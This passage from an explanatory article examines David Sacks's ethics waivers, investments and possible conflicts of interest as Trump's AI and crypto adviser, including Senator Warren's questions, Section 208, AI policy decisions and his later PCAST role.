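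The gains Sacks gave up are impossible to check without sale dates. Suppose he owned $10 million of xAI on the day he took office, and the company's value then rose by half. If he sold on the first day, he gave up a $5 million gain, but if he sold after the rise, he made that gain while advising the president on AI. The Times found that his filings do not include the dates he sold xAI, Meta or Amazon. Amazon and Meta are publicly traded, so his broker would have dated records of any shares he held directly. xAI was private, but a sale of its shares would still leave a contract.

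### OGE's part in the waivers

Hoffman told the Times that OGE had "determined" that Sacks should sell his investments in certain types of AI companies but not in others. OGE may have given that advice, but it did not have the authority to decide. Warrington wrote in the crypto waiver that the White House had consulted OGE, but that the decision was ultimately "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House.

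Trump had fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director about a month before the crypto waiver, and Warren could not tell whether the consultation took place before or after the firing. She addressed her letter to the acting director, Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative and so a senior member of the administration whose ethics he was supposed to oversee.

In her letter to Greer, Warren asked eleven questions and requested answers by 19 May. Besides those about Sacks's total wealth and unfinished sales, she asked when the White House had consulted OGE, what OGE had recommended and whether the White House had followed the advice. She also asked whether Sacks had acquired any new crypto interests since 5 March, and whether OGE thought his work at Craft conflicted with his government role. Her September letter to Sacks cites the letter to Greer but does not mention a reply.

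She also asked OGE to release Sacks's "278e", the public disclosure form, and asked whether it would seek his consent to release his confidential form. He would normally have filed only one of these forms. The Times reported that he took no government pay, which suggests he filed the confidential one.

According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Warren and Stansbury's SEER Act would have required public disclosure, required OGE's agreement to waivers, and made Sacks stay out of more crypto and AI matters that affected his investments. The bill might also have restricted his official contacts with agencies that regulate Craft or do business with it. Public disclosure would have made the most difference, because outsiders could have checked the waivers against his holdings. OGE's veto would have been a weaker safeguard, because the president can dismiss the office's director and put a member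 of his own cabinet in charge. The limits on contacts might have made Sacks's job unworkable, since he chaired a group that included the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees investment firms.

The table sets Warren's main questions about Sacks's finances, from her letters of March and May, against the public record.

| Warren's question | Status | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Had he received ethics waivers? | Answered | Crypto waiver of 5 March 2025; AI waiver posted 13 June 2025 |
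| What did his disclosure forms contain? | Unanswered | Warren's May letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, notes that his form was not public |
| Which matters was he recused from? | Partly answered | Huston's general statement to The New York Times, with no list |
| When did he sell his bitcoin, ether and SOL? | Partly answered | Crypto waiver: before the inauguration, with no exact dates |
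| When did Craft sell its stake in Bitwise? | Partly answered | Craft's website: January 2025, with no contract or exact date |
| What share of his assets was in crypto? | Partly answered | Crypto waiver: under 3.8 percent, counting only private companies |
| What were his investments worth in total? | Unanswered | Neither waiver gives a total |
| Had he finished the sales still pending on 5 March? | Unanswered | The White House counted sales "started or completed" together |
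| Did the White House consult OGE, and what did OGE advise? | Partly answered | Crypto waiver: confirms the consultation but not that OGE agreed |

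## Did his remaining investments conflict with his work on AI policy?

Warren's letters of March and May 2025 covered only crypto, but people had worried about Sacks's AI investments from the start. Four days after his appointment, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warned in *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) that the post could let private businesses benefit from government authority. In a September 2025 letter published by Warren's office, she and her colleagues called him "deeply invested in the crypto and AI companies" he had the power to affect. AI became the main subject of the dispute on 30 November, when The New York Times published its investigation of his portfolio.

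### The policies and the companies that stood to gain

The law firm Mintz (2025) called Sacks the "lead architect" of the AI Action Plan that Trump unveiled in July 2025. Another law firm, Paul Hastings, counted more than 90 federal actions in the plan. They included lighter environmental review for many data-center projects and help for American companies selling AI hardware and software abroad, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*.

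Chipmakers, cloud companies and data-center builders stood to gain most directly. Sacks was selling his stakes in the largest cloud companies, but he still had investments in military technology. The plan promoted American production of autonomous drones, and the Times found that he had stakes in Anduril, Firestorm Labs and Swarm Aero, which make drones and other defense products. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, called including military AI in the plan an "obvious idea." Even if she is right, Sacks could still have had a financial interest in it.

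The Times also mentioned a $159 million Army contract for night-vision goggles that Anduril won in September. This is weaker evidence because Anduril said it had worked with the Army before the plan existed, and nothing connects Sacks to the award.

Sacks also worked to loosen limits on chip exports. In May 2025 he negotiated the sale of 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Some White House officials feared that China would get access to the chips. In July he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in the Oval Office, and by the end of the meeting Trump had cleared Nvidia to sell chips to China. Sacks had argued that the ban was diverting sales to Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei. In December the administration allowed exports of higher-end chips too, according to BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025).

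The Times reported an estimate that Nvidia could make as much as $200 billion from the Emirates deal. For 500,000 chips, that would be $400,000 each, roughly ten times the usual price, so the estimate presumably covers many more chips. The Times did not report that Sacks owned Nvidia shares, and Hoffman said none of Sacks's holdings benefited from the deal. The Times argued that wider use of Nvidia's chips would expand the AI industry and so help Sacks's other investments. That benefit is probably too indirect to fall under Section 208, which requires a direct effect.

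On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a task force to challenge them in court and made some federal funding conditional on states not having "onerous" AI laws, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Sacks had proposed the idea several times before Trump accepted it, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it. The order also assigned Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, to draft a federal law. Their three-page outline has no effect unless Congress acts on it, according to a guest on a Consumer Finance Monitor podcast (transcript, 2026).

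This order was probably the most relevant to Craft's portfolio. Google can afford lawyers in every state, but a start-up that sells AI recruiting software in 30 states may have to follow 30 sets of rules. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer." If he was right, investors in AI start-ups had a lot to gain, and Sacks and Craft had invested in hundreds of them. The benefit is uncertain, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

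### Why the count of AI companies varies

In December 2025, NPR reported, based on public documents, that Sacks and Craft had kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. The Times put the number at 449, out of 708 technology investments. The White House labeled only 11 of the 449 as "A.I. Interests" in his waiver and classified the other 438 as software or hardware companies.

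The Times counted companies as AI companies if they promoted AI products or services on their websites, as a great many software companies did by 2025. The White House looked at whether a company used AI in its core business "in any material way." An accounting software company that added a chatbot could be an AI company by the Times's test but not by the White House's.

Some of the White House's classifications are hard to defend even by its own test. It classed Palantir as "software as a service," although Palantir advertises "A.I.-Powered Automation for Every Decision." Forty-one of the companies have AI in their names, including Resemble.AI and CrewAI, but the White House counted only 11 AI interests in total, so it put at least 30 of the 41 into other categories.

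Under Section 208, whether a government decision directly and predictably affects a company matters more than the company's label, so neither number measures the conflict. Faster permits for data centers might slightly lower the accounting company's cloud bill some years later, an effect too remote to matter. Blocking a state law on automated hiring could help the recruiting start-up immediately, even if the White House calls it a software company.

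The size of the stakes also matters, but it is not in Sacks's public filings. Suppose Craft's stakes in the 438 companies were worth $2 billion and a policy raised their value by 5 percent. The funds would gain $100 million, and the partners' usual fifth of the profit would be $20 million, even though no single company gained much. If the stakes were worth $200 million, the partners would get $2 million.

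### Whether he broke the law

The journalist Robert Wright pointed out in NonZero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* that the Times did not accuse Sacks of doing anything illegal. To prove a violation of Section 208, a prosecutor would have to show that Sacks worked on a particular matter that directly affected one of his holdings, and that he lacked a valid waiver.

The Action Plan as a whole is probably too broad to count as a "particular matter", because federal regulations exclude broad policy options that affect a large and diverse group. Its drone proposals might be narrow enough to qualify. The Emirates deal clearly was a particular matter, since it involved named parties. If the AI waiver had the same limits as the crypto one, it would not have covered such a deal. But Sacks needed a waiver only if the deal affected something he owned, and there is no public evidence that it did.

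His first weeks in office are harder to assess. Trump ordered the Action Plan on 23 January 2025, and the Times dates Sacks's AI waiver to March. Any work he did on AI before the waiver was lawful only if he stayed out of matters that affected his holdings, as the White House says he did. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* reports that his lawyers at Clare Locke, in a letter to the Times, disputed the suggestion that he had improperly shaped policy before he received his AI ethics letter. A list of his meetings and recusals from those weeks would help settle the question.

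Sacks also stayed on the board of Glue, a start-up he co-founded that sells an AI-assisted chat platform. Because he was a director, Glue's interests counted as his own under Section 208, however few shares he held. Hoffman said Sacks kept the seat because "it was allowed." That could be true if the waiver covered Glue or he avoided matters that affected it.

His podcast, *All-In*, raised a different problem. Federal ethics rules bar officials from using their public office for private gain, and breaking that rule can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime. Sacks originally planned for *All-In* to host the July 2025 summit at which Trump presented the Action Plan, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a co-host. The podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events, according to a proposal seen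 by the Times. Hoffman said that the reception never took place and that the podcast lost money on the event.

The Times estimated that ticket sales for the podcast's annual conference rose from $15 million to $21 million in 2025. Sacks gave up the podcast's revenue from AI and crypto companies but could still share in ticket sales. His White House job may have helped sell tickets, though the podcast was already popular.

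### Whether the waivers were sound

A waiver can be legally valid even if the reasoning behind it is poor. Kathleen Clark, the ethics specialist who called Sacks's waivers a "sham," told NPR that they gave him "carte blanche" to influence AI policy in ways that could greatly affect his finances (Allyn, 2025, *Trump's AI adviser faces questions over use of position*). She also said the White House had aimed to let him profit. Her criticism of the reasoning has good support. The White House left hundreds of companies out of the AI category while conceding that many would probably use AI later, and it published no dollar values. Her claim about the White House's motive is much harder to prove, because the White House did have Sacks start selling his stakes in the largest AI companies, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted to enrich him.

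Sacks replied on his podcast that OGE had reviewed his investments and that "they're the ones who concluded that I did not have any conflicts." This can't be quite right, because the White House made the decision, and an official with no conflicting interest does not need a waiver.

Sacks also said that the job had cost him a lot of money, but losing money on the investments he sold would not rule out a conflict of interest over those he kept.

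In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, Lisa Gilbert, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, said Sacks should resign and Congress should investigate whether he had "improperly benefited himself." Her colleague Jon Golinger wanted Congress to radically reform or abolish the special government employee category, which included Sacks. The statement went too far in saying that this status exempted him from key anti-corruption laws, since the main one, Section 208, still covered him.

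Sacks's lawyers at Clare Locke argued that Congress had created the special government employee category to bring private-sector experts into government. They also accused the Times of playing down similar conflicts among Democrats who had held the same status, naming Anita Dunn and Huma Abedin, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. The comparison may support a charge of partisanship against the Times, but it does not justify Sacks's waivers.

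The lawyers wrote their letter five days before the article appeared, as Wright noted, so some of it answered reporters' questions rather than claims the Times printed. For example, they objected to a reference to a dinner between Sacks and Huang that never happened, and the Times removed the reference. The Times said it remained confident in its reporting.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said Sacks had addressed potential conflicts and called his insights "an invaluable asset." Shontell (2025) also made the case for expertise in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* She asked whether readers would rather have AI policy made by an experienced AI investor or by someone like Orrin Hatch, the senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money. Sacks told her that think-tank intellectuals "don't have a feel for how the technology industry really works."

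Practical experience is an advantage, and strict divestment rules probably discourage some capable people from serving. But the White House could also have looked for an expert with fewer investments or one willing to sell more of them. The test it used for his crypto waiver also required more than expertise. Shontell herself called for "radical transparency" from people close to the president, which is hard to reconcile with undisclosed values and sale dates.

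### Whether his interests shaped his advice

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told the Times that Sacks was a prime example of ethical conflicts in the administration. But he later told NPR in December, "My bigger problem is his judgment." Bannon wanted AI companies to stop pursuing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until the risks were better understood. He said Sacks cared about the technology industry's dominance and not about public safety. If Bannon is right, Sacks would have given the same bad advice even if he had sold all his shares.

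Bannon also feared that Sacks and his allies would seek a taxpayer bailout if AI investments collapsed. Sacks had called loudly for the government to rescue Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In November 2025 he wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI," but weeks later he warned that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession." The two statements are compatible, but anyone seeking a bailout could use the warning to argue for one.

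There is some evidence that Sacks's investments influenced him. The policies he supported generally favored the kinds of companies he had invested in, and some of his White House colleagues questioned his priorities. He also gave his friends in the industry unusual access to the White House.

Other evidence suggests that Sacks's investments did not drive his policy positions. Many people without his investments share his view that regulation would slow American companies and help China. He worked hard for chip exports, although they would have brought little direct benefit to his known holdings. Shontell cited an estimated net worth of $2 billion and thought it unlikely that he had come to Washington mainly to make money.

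These facts don't settle the question. A person who has spent his career investing in start-ups may sincerely believe that what helps start-ups helps the country, and his investments may make that belief easier to hold. Wright argued that Sacks would have had a conflict even if he had opposed the policies that helped his portfolio, because his public duties would still have been in tension with his private finances. Similarly, prosecutors don't have to prove under Section 208 that money changed an official's advice.

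Many of Sacks's defenders had interests of their own. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who all supported him publicly, know him and the industry well but also run companies that his policies affected. Benioff called the Times's work "almost strategic sabotage," according to TheWrap's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Slams NYT Over David Sacks Article*.

### PCAST and his influence after March 2026

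Sacks left his post as special adviser in March 2026 and became co-chair of PCAST. Trump appointed the council's first members on 25 March, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of Sacks, counted 12 of the 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. Sacks called the council's members "external advisors," according to PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*.

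The ethics rules for such advisers depend on how the government appoints them. Outside experts on federal advisory committees usually serve as special government employees, so Section 208 covers them and they normally file confidential financial disclosures. A regulation lets them work on matters affecting their employer's whole industry, but the exemption does not cover stock they own in the employer. Sacks might therefore need no waiver for his job at Craft but could still need one for his share of its funds. The White House could grant that waiver under the looser test for advisory committees.

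Some committees also have "representative" members, who speak for an outside group and are not government employees. Section 208 does not apply to them. Sacks said in March that he was no longer a special government employee, according to an article the Institute for Family Studies reposted as *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). He may have meant only that his old appointment had ended. It is unclear whether he has received a new waiver for PCAST. If he has, anyone can request a copy.

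Sacks also had influence outside the council. On 21 May, Trump was about to sign an executive order on advanced AI when Sacks called him to object. Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls, Fortune (2026) reported, and Trump did not sign. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). It gave the government 30 days to review a new model, instead of 90, and the review was voluntary. Sacks called the 30-day period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026).

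The companies developing the most advanced models gained most from the shorter review. Sacks had been selling his stakes in such companies, including Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta, so he may have had little direct interest left. Section 208 covers only what people do as government officers or employees, so it also matters whether he called the president in that role or as a private citizen, who is free to offer an opinion. Advisory committees generally have to meet in public and keep records, but neither requirement applies to a private phone call.

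Later in June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Sacks was stepping back from day-to-day involvement. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing Sacks's work inside the White House, and the commerce and treasury secretaries had taken larger roles. Trump did not always share Sacks's views. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reported that Sacks warned against government ownership of AI companies on 5 June, and that Trump spoke favorably later that day of giving the public a share in them.

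Sacks remained a prominent opponent of regulation. In August he argued that a federal AI agency would make companies wait in long queues, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the state offices that issue driver's licenses, Fortune (2026) reported. In September he said that fears of AI harming people were "becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). The headline called him a "top Trump adviser" six months after he had left the job. That month he also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. The resignation had prompted new calls for AI reform, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

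His firm, Craft, also has links to the political campaign against AI regulation. Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that Craft's president, Mark Woolway, and its chief operating officer, Brian Murray, are two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group that Sacks endorsed at its launch in March. Murray is also a director of BitGo. Craft said that it was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterms, but Hashim found no sign that the money had materialized.
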